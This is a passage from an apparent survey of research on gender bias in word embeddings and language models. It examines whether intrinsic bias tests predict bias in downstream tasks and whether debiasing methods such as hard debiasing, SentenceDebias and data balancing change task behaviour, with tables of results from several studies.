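In their second study, they asked models how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Fable 5's averages were 4.79 and 5.06. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4-Flash showed no gender bias, although Llama rejected all the violence, answering 1 every time, and DeepSeek accepted all of it, answering 7 every time.

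Eight of the ten models treated the genders differently in at least one of the two studies, but a model's result in one study poorly predicted its result in the other. GPT-5.5 showed no difference between the two sets of phrases but had one of the largest gaps in the dilemmas, while DeepSeek V4-Flash showed the opposite pattern.

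## Whether test scores predict bias in a task

Bias tests that disagree with one another could still be useful if some of them predicted how a system treats people when it performs a task. Most research on debiasing embeddings assumes that improving a bias score on word vectors will make the programs built on those vectors fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked this.

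To check whether test scores predict bias in a task, researchers measure both in many systems and calculate the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that neither helps to predict the other, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

### Embeddings made more and less biased in steps

A correlation is informative only if the systems differ in bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created those differences by making some embeddings less biased than normal and others more biased. They scored each embedding with the word-association test and measured how differently a program built on that embedding treated different groups.

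They changed the bias in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the text before training the embedding. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. They always removed less than 5% of the text. The second was to move the vectors of a finished embedding, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided hard debiasing because it leaves a word's neighbours largely unchanged, so they expected it to improve the score without affecting the program.

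They trained hundreds of models, using both word2vec and fastText embeddings. In English, they built programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to and tested them on WinoBias. They also built programs that detect English hate speech and tested them on 10,000 tweets, which they labelled by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. In Spanish, they studied the detection of hate speech against women and against migrants.

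For each program, the researchers compared recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of the program's findings that are correct) between groups. If a hate-speech detector has low recall for tweets aimed at women, it leaves abuse of women online, and if its precision is low, many of the tweets it flags are harmless.

No correlation held across all conditions. The clearest positive one was for word2vec on WinoBias, where the association score correlated moderately with the gaps in both precision and recall. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the strongest link here because the association test and WinoBias both use words about careers. With fastText, the same comparison showed no significant correlation. FastText builds a word's vector from the vectors of its fragments, so every word that shares a fragment with "childish" also influences its vector. This may make the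 effects of debiasing harder to predict.

In English hate-speech detection, association-test scores seemed unrelated to bias in the task, but for recall this was because two opposite trends cancelled out. The correlation was moderately positive when the researchers had changed the vectors after training and moderately negative when they had removed sentences from the training data. A team that used only the first method could have concluded that the association test works, while one that used only the second could have concluded that a better score makes the program less fair.

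The choice of embedding could reverse the direction of the bias. Before any changes, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women when it was built on fastText, and 4 points lower when it was built on word2vec.

The Spanish experiments showed no positive correlation for gender in any condition, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText. For migrants, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow condition, and the researchers think it was probably noise. The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they have fewer data points. The researchers had to rewrite the Spanish association test. In the existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors.

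The study's title overstates its results by saying that intrinsic measures "do not correlate" with bias in applications, although some correlations did appear. The results still support its advice to test the application itself, because the score is informative only for some combinations of word list, embedding, task and debiasing method, and a developer can identify those only by testing the application.

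### The same experiment with matching words

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the association test and the tasks had mostly measured different biases. For instance, one of the word lists contrasts maths with the arts, while WinoBias concerns jobs such as doctor and secretary. An embedding could associate men with maths without associating them with medicine, so a weak correlation might show only that these are separate stereotypes.

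They repeated the English experiments with words from each task's own data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words especially common in hateful tweets, in other tweets, and in tweets aimed at each gender. They compared 45 versions of an embedding, more than twice as many as in the earlier study. They used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The table gives the correlations between the association test and the gaps in the task.

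| Task | Embedding | Words from the task | Words from the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias | fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, by gender | word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, by gender | fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The association test predicted the WinoBias gap well with matching words, even for fastText, but the link disappeared with the original words. The moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec did not reappear either.

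However, the experiment cannot show that matching the test words made the correlations stronger, because Katô and Miyao also matched the words they used to alter the embeddings. Where the correlations were strong, they had moved occupations closer to or further from "he" and "she", measured those distances, and tested a program on linking the same occupations with the same pronouns. Where the correlations were weak, they had altered words about careers, families, science and the arts, and this may have had little effect on the occupations in WinoBias.

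They also warn against using the association test in place of WinoBias. One embedding had an association score of zero but still produced a gap of about 10 points between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A developer who relied on the association score would have thought this embedding was unbiased.

Matching the words helped little with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The association test measures only individual words, while a detector has to classify the whole tweet. WinoBias is closer to the association test because the program only has to choose which occupation a pronoun refers to.

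Test scores and bias in a task may still be faintly linked. An embedding that associates men with hateful words should make a detector flag more tweets aimed at men, which would raise recall for those tweets and lower precision. The four correlations for precision and recall with matching words all have the expected sign, and so do the four from a similar comparison by race. Only one of the eight is statistically significant, and it is too weak (0.33) to help a developer choose between embeddings.

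### Studies of BERT and similar models

Contextual models take much more computing power to train than static embeddings, so researchers mostly compared existing models instead of training dozens of new ones. Cao and colleagues (2022) compared 19, mainly versions of BERT and GPT-2. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) compared scores from tests on vectors and word probabilities with bias in three tasks involving toxic comments, hate speech and sentiment, and found weak correlations.

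Cao and colleagues attributed this partly to noisy data and partly to mismatches, since a test and a task might define bias differently or cover different groups of people. Katô and Miyao report that Cao and colleagues also tried choosing the test words from the task's data, which affected the correlations much as the later experiment on embeddings did. Katô and Miyao's main criticism is that none of the 19 models had been debiased. They argue that a study of correlation needs many data points with different levels of bias.

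Kaneko and colleagues did include debiased models. They took seven models of the BERT type and made three debiased versions of each, for a total of 28. They scored these on three tests that use sentences from StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, and measured bias in three tasks:

- predicting occupations in Bias in Bios;
- rating how similar two sentences are, where "A nurse is walking" should be as similar to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking";
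- judging whether one sentence follows from another, where "The accountant ate a bagel" should neither imply nor rule out that a man ate it.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often, across all pairs of models, the test and the task rank the same model as more biased. A value of 0 means that the rankings match for half the pairs, as they would by chance. The highest value, 0.53, was between StereoSet and the similarity task, and means that the rankings matched for about 76% of pairs. Only one of the other eight values was significant. None of the tests predicted bias in occupation prediction, where the values ranged from −0.20 to −0.02.

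Scoring the models after fine-tuning them for the task did not generally improve the match, even though those scores could reflect any bias that fine-tuning can add. Only three of the nine values increased, and the only significant one fell to 0.38.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, had more mixed results when they fine-tuned five models on Bias in Bios. One version of the association test, which uses the vector of the word itself instead of the whole sentence, correlated strongly with the gap between men and women. CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. They conclude that current tests do not correlate with unfair allocation in tasks, yet recommend that version of the association test because it seems to correlate well with at least one kind of task bias.

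They also found that small changes in wording can alter a test's results. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and ranked the sets by how biased BERT's vectors for them were, using several sentence templates that were supposed to add no meaning. If the templates were neutral, the rankings should have matched, but many of the correlations between them were weak and some were negative. The rankings from "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. The results were more stable when the researchers used the vector of the word itself.

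The text researchers use to run a test can matter just as much. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied occupation classifiers trained on different versions of Bias in Bios: the original biographies, data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and biographies without explicitly gendered words. The intrinsic test measured how easily a program could recover gender from the model's vectors.

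This test's results on the biographies correlated with one measure of bias in the classifier's predictions, with an *r*² of 0.567, which means they accounted for about 57% of the variation in that measure. With WinoBias sentences instead, the same test on the same models gave an *r*² of 0.025. The intrinsic test was therefore informative only when it used text from the task.

Orgad and Belinkov also showed that conclusions about bias can depend on the task measure. For one classifier, they compared the gap in precision between women and men across the 28 occupations. On the original test biographies, precision favoured women more in occupations with a larger share of women (correlation 0.71). When they balanced the test set so that every occupation had as many women as men, the correlation reversed, to −0.80 if they did so by repeating some biographies and −0.89 if by removing some. The corresponding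 correlation for the true positive rate gap barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

Precision is sensitive to balancing because it depends on who is in the test set. If there are few male nurses, even a few men wrongly labelled as nurses will make up a large share of the men with that label. The true positive rate depends only on people who really are nurses. Whether an intrinsic test appears to predict bias could therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses and who is in the test data.

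Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on debiasing and found that a third reported no task measure and most of the others used three or fewer. They recommend using several measures and balanced test sets. Balancing makes it easier to see what the model itself contributes, but real applicants for nursing jobs are not half men, so an employer would also need figures for a realistic mix.

### What a correlation across a few models can show

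These studies disagree partly because most of them included few models, so a high correlation can easily arise by chance and a real one can easily be missed. The table shows how large an ordinary correlation must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The thresholds for rank correlations differ somewhat.

| Number of models | Study of this size | Smallest significant correlation |
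|---|---|---|
| 5 | Delobelle and colleagues | 0.88 |
| 19 | Cao and colleagues | 0.46 |
| 28 | Kaneko and colleagues | 0.37 |
| 45 | Katô and Miyao | 0.29 |

If a test and a task have a correlation of 0.8 across five models, the standard calculation shows that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 45 models, the same correlation would narrow the range to about 0.66 to 0.89. The strong correlation that Delobelle and colleagues found for one version of the association test therefore justifies studying that version further, but not relying on it.

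The 28 models in Kaneko and colleagues' study are four versions each of seven originals. Versions of the same model have much in common, so these 28 provide less information than 28 unrelated models would.

Random noise in the scores weakens correlations further. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest comes from accidents such as the wording of the test sentences. In the standard formula,

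measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task measure)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to measure a correlation of only 0.4. A study of 19 models would usually miss this, since a correlation must reach 0.46 to be statistically significant in a sample that size. The disagreement between similar templates suggests that some tests have low reliability. In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in large language models, whose bias scores changed significantly when they made the test text more or less formal.

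More models and cleaner data would solve the problem of noise, but a test might still measure a different bias from the one that affects the task. For example, a perfectly reliable test of whether a model associates men with maths might not predict whether it recognises female surgeons. The strong correlations came mainly from studies in which the test and the task shared words or text. This suggests that an intrinsic test can predict bias in a task that closely resembles it, but such a test has limited use because a developer with the task's data can usually measure the bias directly.

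Studies that alter one embedding in steps test whether lowering a model's score makes it fairer, which is what a developer debiasing that model needs to know. A company choosing between products needs comparisons of different models, because only those test whether the model with the best score is also the fairest.

### Artificial tests and realistic writing tasks

Lum and colleagues compared chatbots from a buyer's point of view. They used the same 40 occupations from WinoBias throughout, which avoids one kind of mismatch. The first version of their study, from 2024, covered three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

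The researchers gave the models three writing tasks that people might give a chatbot. One was a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job. Another was a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary user that helps designers plan a product. The third was a paragraph about a worker, written simply for people learning English. The models wrote 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, and the researchers classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns.

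They then calculated three scores for each task:

- **Neutrality** is the average distance from an even split. For each occupation, it takes the difference between the male and female shares and ignores the sign.
- **Skew** is the average of the male share minus the female share.
- **Stereotype** is the average of the share that agrees with the occupation's stereotype minus the share that contradicts it.

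An example with two invented models and two occupations shows how the scores differ.

| Invented model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of carpenters male | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Makes 90% of nurses and 90% of carpenters female | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The researchers compared these scores with the results of three artificial tests. They measured neutrality and skew from the probabilities of male and female words after fragments such as "accountant is". They measured stereotype by asking the models whom the pronouns in WinoBias sentences referred to.

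Among the Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. But in the nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three tasks with three scores each), it was the least biased only twice, for neutrality in the language exercises and for skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one three times in nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

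Random variation in the texts is unlikely to explain this. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of a skew score is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The small number of models is a more serious limitation, because a choice among three or four can easily be wrong by chance.

In their 2025 published version, Lum and colleagues raised the number of models to nine, including GPT-4, and replaced the WinoBias questions so that all three artificial scores came from the same sentence fragments. They again found no significant correlation between the artificial and realistic scores, and picking the least biased model by the artificial scores still worked no better than chance.

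With nine models, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study does not rule out a moderate link. Lum and colleagues' main conclusion is accordingly that there is "not yet evidence" that the standard tests are reliable guides to bias in real use. That lack of evidence still matters to anyone choosing a model, because a developer who advertises a better score should be able to show that it predicts bias in real use.

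The realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another, even though they used the same occupations and the same three scores. A teacher could not use a model's results on bedtime stories to predict how biased its language exercises would be. If this holds more widely, each use would need its own test, and replacing an artificial benchmark with a single realistic one would not be enough.

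Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, though closer to real use than the standard tests, do not fully match it. They chose the tasks from media reports about how people use chatbots, wrote the prompts themselves, and did not measure any effect on readers. They advise a teacher worried about gender balance to test the exact use she has in mind. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

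### Why different tests rank models differently

The 2026 comparison of ten bias tests on frontier models, which found that the tests rank the models differently, fits this pattern. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, suggest one reason. They ranked five models with three common methods, and kept the groups of people the same and the number of prompts similar where they could:

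- In the question-answering method, they used BBQ and counted correct answers.
- In the judging method, they asked leading questions that assume a stereotype, and another language model rated the replies for bias.
- In the sentiment method, they changed only the group in a prompt and measured how much more positive or negative the replies became.

For nationality bias, the smaller Llama 3.1 model ranked last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ.

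Berrayana and colleagues think caution may explain the difference. In one BBQ story, the speaker wishes that only an Iranian friend had come to a party, because "the other one", who is British, was rude to everyone. When asked who is a rude guest, Mistral Large named the British friend, which BBQ counts as correct. The Llama model replied that the question could not be answered and lost the point. The other two methods tend to reward this caution. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model is biased, or only that it tends to avoid answering.

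Another weakness of the judging method is that the judge, the larger Llama 3.1 model, was also one of the five models ranked, so it rated its own replies and those of a closely related model.

### From probabilities to decisions

Even a test that measures the right preference may give a wrong estimate of its effect if an application uses the model's output differently from the test. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) examines this problem in six decision models, a recent type of language model that software uses to sort and route cases. A decision model gives a probability for each possible answer, and the application normally acts on the most likely one.

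Counting only a model's most likely answer can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Havinga showed the models short phrases by children with no clue to the writer's gender. Between "girl" and "boy", Cloudflare's model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but 89% of its most likely answers that named one of the two were "girl". On BBQ gender questions with too little information to answer, Perplexity's model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 65%, but chose that person in 81% of the cases where it named someone.

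A small difference in probability can also have little effect on decisions, because it changes a decision only if "yes" and "no" were already almost equally likely. Havinga gave the models 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, a transplant or a visa, and changed only the person's age, race or gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, but the average difference was never more than 1.5 percentage points. Changing a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of 3,150 decisions, or 1% to 3.5%.

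Some of those changes were noise. Jev, a commercial model and one of the six, gave a different decision in 135 of 9,450 cases when Havinga repeated the same requests.

An application may also ignore answers below a certain confidence level, as the makers of these models advise. On the BBQ questions with too little information, this removed many answers that wrongly named a person, but in three of the six models it removed a smaller share of the stereotyped answers than of the others. IBM's model named a person 347 times, and 76% of those answers agreed with the stereotype. Of the 212 answers that passed the confidence threshold, 85% did. The threshold reduced the number of stereotyped answers, but they made up a larger share of the answers that remained, so an auditor has to apply the same threshold as the application to see what its users will get.

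## Whether debiasing a model changes what it does in a task

To learn how debiasing affects a model's behavior in a task, researchers have to debias the model, train or prompt it for the task, and measure how it treats men and women there, because a correlation between test scores and task bias does not show the effect of debiasing. Prost and colleagues did this in 2019 with the occupation classifier from Bias in Bios and found that hard debiasing made the classifier less fair.

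### Hard debiasing on Bias in Bios

Researchers trained neural networks to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from their biography. The networks used GloVe word vectors that stayed fixed during training. One network used the ordinary vectors and another used hard-debiased ones. A third used the ordinary vectors, but the researchers deleted explicitly gendered words from the biographies.

The fourth used "strong debiasing", which removes the gender component from every word, including words such as "she" that hard debiasing leaves unchanged. It also gives both words in each listed pair, such as "he" and "she", the same vector, so the network receives the same input for either word.

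| Version | Accuracy | Average true positive rate gap | Accuracy of a classifier guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing raised the gap from 9.1 to 11.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Strong debiasing cut the gap to 6.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting the gendered words did about as well on fairness but lowered accuracy more, because it also removed the other information those words carried.

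The last column helps explain these results. After training each network, Prost and colleagues froze it and trained a separate classifier to predict the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography. The classifier was right 86% of the time with ordinary vectors and 88% with hard debiasing, so hard debiasing had left the network with slightly more information about gender. With strong debiasing, accuracy fell to 66%. That is close to the minimum one could expect, because occupation is itself correlated with gender. Based on the dataset's counts, always guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right about 63% of the time.

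### Why hard debiasing made gender easier to detect

Prost and colleagues traced the problem to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. They measured how far each word's ordinary vector extends along the gender direction and averaged this over the biography. The averages for men (−0.166) and women (−0.138) differed little compared with the wide variation between biographies, so they predicted gender poorly. When the researchers averaged only the gender-specific words, men and women separated clearly, because the neutral words no longer obscured the signal from words like "she".

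In an invented example, two biographies have 20 words each, including one pronoun. "She" has a gender component of 0.5 and "he" has −0.5. The neutral words happen to average −0.20 in the woman's biography and −0.12 in the man's.

| | Woman's biography | Man's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Before hard debiasing | (0.5 − 19 × 0.20) / 20 = −0.165 | (−0.5 − 19 × 0.12) / 20 = −0.139 |
| After hard debiasing | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 | −0.5 / 20 = −0.025 |

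Before debiasing, the average for the woman's biography is more male than the average for the man's. Afterwards, the neutral words contribute nothing to the average, so its sign shows the person's gender. A network that can identify gender this easily can learn that surgeons are usually men and use that in its predictions.

Strong debiasing works best when its two steps are combined. Removing the gender component from every word without merging pairs such as "he" and "she" produced a gap of 10.3 points, larger than the gap with no debiasing. The two words still differed in other parts of their vectors, and the network could use those differences. Merging the pairs alone reduced the gap to 8.0 points.

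Prost and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference between 6.9 and 7.0 points is too small to interpret, although the increase to 11.9 is much larger. Strong debiasing suits only some tasks. A program can predict occupations without distinguishing "he" from "she", but it needs that distinction to translate or to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Prost and colleagues worked with static embeddings, but developers who use a pre-trained model such as BERT usually fine-tune all of it, so the model itself changes as it learns the task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the idea behind debiasing such a model before fine-tuning the "bias transfer hypothesis". It holds that stereotypes learned in pre-training pass into the fine-tuned task system and do harm there. A weaker version holds only that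 the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm. If either version is right, a company that releases a debiased model makes every product built on it fairer.

They tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a model of the BERT type, by changing the bias in the model before fine-tuning it on Bias in Bios. They used a version of the biographies without pronouns, so the classifier had to rely on less direct clues to gender. The changes were drastic:

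- They replaced the pre-trained model with one that had random parameters and no pre-training at all.
- They added random noise to the model's word vectors.
- They applied SentenceDebias, which subtracts the gender directions from a vector, and multiplied the amount it subtracts by various factors, up to 50. With negative factors it added gender instead.

Before fine-tuning each version of the model, the researchers measured its bias by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", using the same 28 occupations as the task. After fine-tuning, they measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified each occupation for men than for women.

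The changes greatly altered the first measure but hardly affected the second. Across occupations, the pattern of task bias in the model without pre-training had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern in the pre-trained one. The correlation was 0.96 between the patterns with no debiasing and with SentenceDebias at 50 times its normal strength. The gaps also stayed about the same size, which a high correlation alone would not show. At every level of SentenceDebias, the classifier's rate of recognising male surgeons was still about 1.3 times its rate for female surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, which had no pre-training, had the same ratio in 2019. Pre-training raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3% but does not seem to have caused the gap.

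Steed and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a program that detects toxic comments, where pre-training mattered a little more. Adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias against comments that mention a social group, but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

### A second test with other debiasing methods

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) objected to how Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. SentenceDebias changes the model's final vectors, which the model uses to choose between "he" and "she". A test comparing those words' probabilities will show a large improvement even if the model still associates occupations with gender internally. But when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test to look at the probabilities of stereotyped words, SentenceDebias still did best. The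 objection also doesn't affect the results for noise and for models without pre-training.

Their own experiment supports the main finding. They used large versions of BERT and ALBERT and 14 occupations from Bias in Bios (the seven with the most women and the seven with the most men). Besides SentenceDebias, they tried gender-swapping during pre-training and Context-debias, which retrains a model until the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. They also changed the biographies used for fine-tuning.

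| Change | Gap with BERT | Gap with ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.137 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Gender-swapping in pre-training | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Gender-swapping in the biographies | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Gender-swapping in both | 0.116 | 0.115 |

None of the three methods that change only the pre-trained model made a clear difference. Swapping genders in the biographies helped somewhat, and swapping them in both pre-training and the biographies gave the lowest gaps in the table. Tokpo and colleagues call the effect of changing the task data significant, but the margins around these figures are 0.01 to 0.03, as large as most of the improvements.

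SentenceDebias looked much fairer on a second measure. Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each test biography and recorded how much the classifier's probabilities changed. The average change was 0.051 with ordinary BERT and only 0.007 with SentenceDebias. Yet the classifier using SentenceDebias still classified women's and men's biographies correctly at different rates. A test that only swapped gendered words would have missed this gap, probably because women's and men's biographies also differ in many other words, which swapping leaves unchanged.

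They also checked how much gender bias remained in the models by training a simple classifier on gendered words and then using it to sort stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", by gender. For ordinary BERT, the classifier's answers matched the stereotype 78% of the time, where 50% would mean no trace was left. After SentenceDebias, they still matched 76% of the time, although the classifier's average confidence above an even guess fell from 0.20 to 0.02. SentenceDebias made the stereotype signal very weak but didn't remove it, and fine-tuning can strengthen a weak signal that helps predict the right answer.

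### Whether changing the task data works better

Steed and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, and found that the best predictor of the task gap was the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the classifier's true positive rate for women, relative to men, was about 6.5% higher. Reducing the pre-trained model's bias by as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

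This may also explain why some correlation studies find a link between intrinsic tests and task bias. The two had a correlation of 0.43 in the unaltered RoBERTa. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to a common cause, since Wikipedia and the biographies come from the same society and contain many of the same associations. Such a correlation can exist even if changing the pre-trained model has no effect on the task.

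Steed and colleagues tried to reduce the task bias by balancing the fine-tuning data. They removed biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had as many women as men, but the bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the patterns before and after. The share of women had predicted the gap, but equalising it did little to close the gap. Balancing changes the number of biographies of each gender but not their wording. If male nurses write about their work differently from female nurses, a classifier can still be worse at recognising the men as nurses.

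Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov got a different result with the same model and dataset in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). In their unbalanced version, the gap between women and men had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in an occupation. Balancing the data by removing biographies reduced the correlation to 0.32 and improved several other measures of bias. The results may differ because Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in. "She" is a useful clue that someone is a nurse in unbalanced data but not in balanced data, where using it does not help the classifier. Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, which left only subtler differences that balancing cannot remove.

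Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the improvement extended to the model's internal vectors. They scored how easily a small program could learn people's gender from those vectors. They also froze the model and retrained only its final layer, which turns a vector into an occupation, on the original unbalanced data. If debiasing had changed the frozen part of the model, this retraining should not fully restore the bias.

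| Change to the fine-tuning data | Ease of reading gender from the model | Correlation of gap with share of women | The same after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the bias came back with the most successful method, which was removing biographies. Removing them had mainly trained the final layer not to use gender, while the rest of the model still represented gender almost as clearly as before. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Deleting gendered words did change the model's internal representations, but it had barely reduced the bias on this measure, so little bias could return.

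Gender-swapping had a more lasting effect in a program that works out whom pronouns refer to. It cut the program's WinoBias gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After the researchers retrained the final layer on the original text, the gap rose to 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 points for a retrained model that had never been debiased.

Superficial debiasing still helps a company that keeps using the classifier exactly as trained, which gets the smaller gap wherever in the network the change lies. The danger comes when somebody replaces the model's final layer and trains it for another purpose, believing it is already debiased.

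### When debiasing carried over to a new task

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) proposed reusing debiased models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned it again on a second dataset with no further debiasing. If the reduction in bias lasted, one organisation could do the difficult work of debiasing and others could build on its model without collecting data on anyone's gender.

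The results were best for hate speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". Jin and colleagues trained a detector in two rounds, using the first to make the model rely less on 25 words for groups. They then measured how unevenly the detector wrongly flagged sentences about different groups. When both rounds used data from the same source, the score was 21.5 without a first round, 17.7 with an ordinary first round and 10.0 with a first round that included debiasing.

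For gender, the study used adversarial training, and the benefit was smaller. It split the Bias in Bios dataset into halves and used one for each round.

| How the model reached the second half | Average true positive rate gap, in points |
|---|---|
| No first round | 13.8 |
| Ordinary first round | 12.6 |
| Debiased first round | 12.0 |
| No first round, debiased on the second half itself | 9.6 |

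The gap fell by 1.8 points, but 1.2 of those came from the extra training data, leaving about 0.6 for debiasing. Directly debiasing the final classifier lowered the gap more than twice as much as the whole two-round procedure did.

When the second task was different, prior training increased bias. A model trained directly to work out whom pronouns refer to had a WinoBias gap of 8.0 points. Training it on the biographies first raised the gap to 10.5 points, or to 9.3 if that first round was debiased. Jin and colleagues are right that some of the debiasing carried over, but skipping the first round would have left a smaller gap. They acknowledge that their method does not rival debiasing the task system directly and that developers may still need to test the result.

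van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, found a much clearer effect in a small model of an older type, which they trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. Because they could follow the whole training process, they saw the model gradually concentrate gender in a single number of each word's vector. By the end, a classifier that used only this number could tell male words from female ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for the full vector.

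They then used nullspace projection to remove the directions that revealed gender from the word vectors, one at a time. They measured the effect with a sentence-similarity test like the one Kaneko and colleagues used, comparing sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. After three rounds, the average difference between the two similarity scores had fallen to just above 0.01 and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its language got worse from the fourth round on.

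The first round of debiasing reduced the female bias in the word vectors but increased the male bias, and it took several more rounds to reduce both. A developer who stopped after the first round could have made things worse for one group even though the average improved.

This experiment gives good evidence that changing a model's word vectors can affect what it computes from them. But van der Wal and colleagues did not fine-tune the model after debiasing it, whereas in the experiments by Steed, Tokpo and their colleagues, the model could relearn the associations from a new set of human-written examples. Van der Wal and colleagues also call sentence similarity a downstream task, but they measured it directly on the model's own vectors with sentences built from templates, so it is closer to an intrinsic test than to sorting biographies.

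### Models that users adapt by prompting

Most people who use a large language model only prompt it, which doesn't change its parameters. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias in a pre-trained model persists when the model is prompted. They worried that developers would read the earlier studies as proof that such bias is harmless.

They used two sizes of Llama 3, along with Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, all of them open models. The material was WinoBias, with its sentences about pairs of workers. They first measured the bias in the model's own continuation of a text, and then gave it the same sentences as multiple-choice questions, with both occupations and "Unknown" as options. Some prompts also contained three solved examples. They scored every version in the same way:

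selection bias of an occupation = how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

A model that picks "carpenter" for 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she" has a selection bias of 50 points for carpenters. Sivakumar and colleagues compared each model's selection bias for 40 occupations before and after prompting. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, with or without the solved examples. On questions from BBQ, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion.

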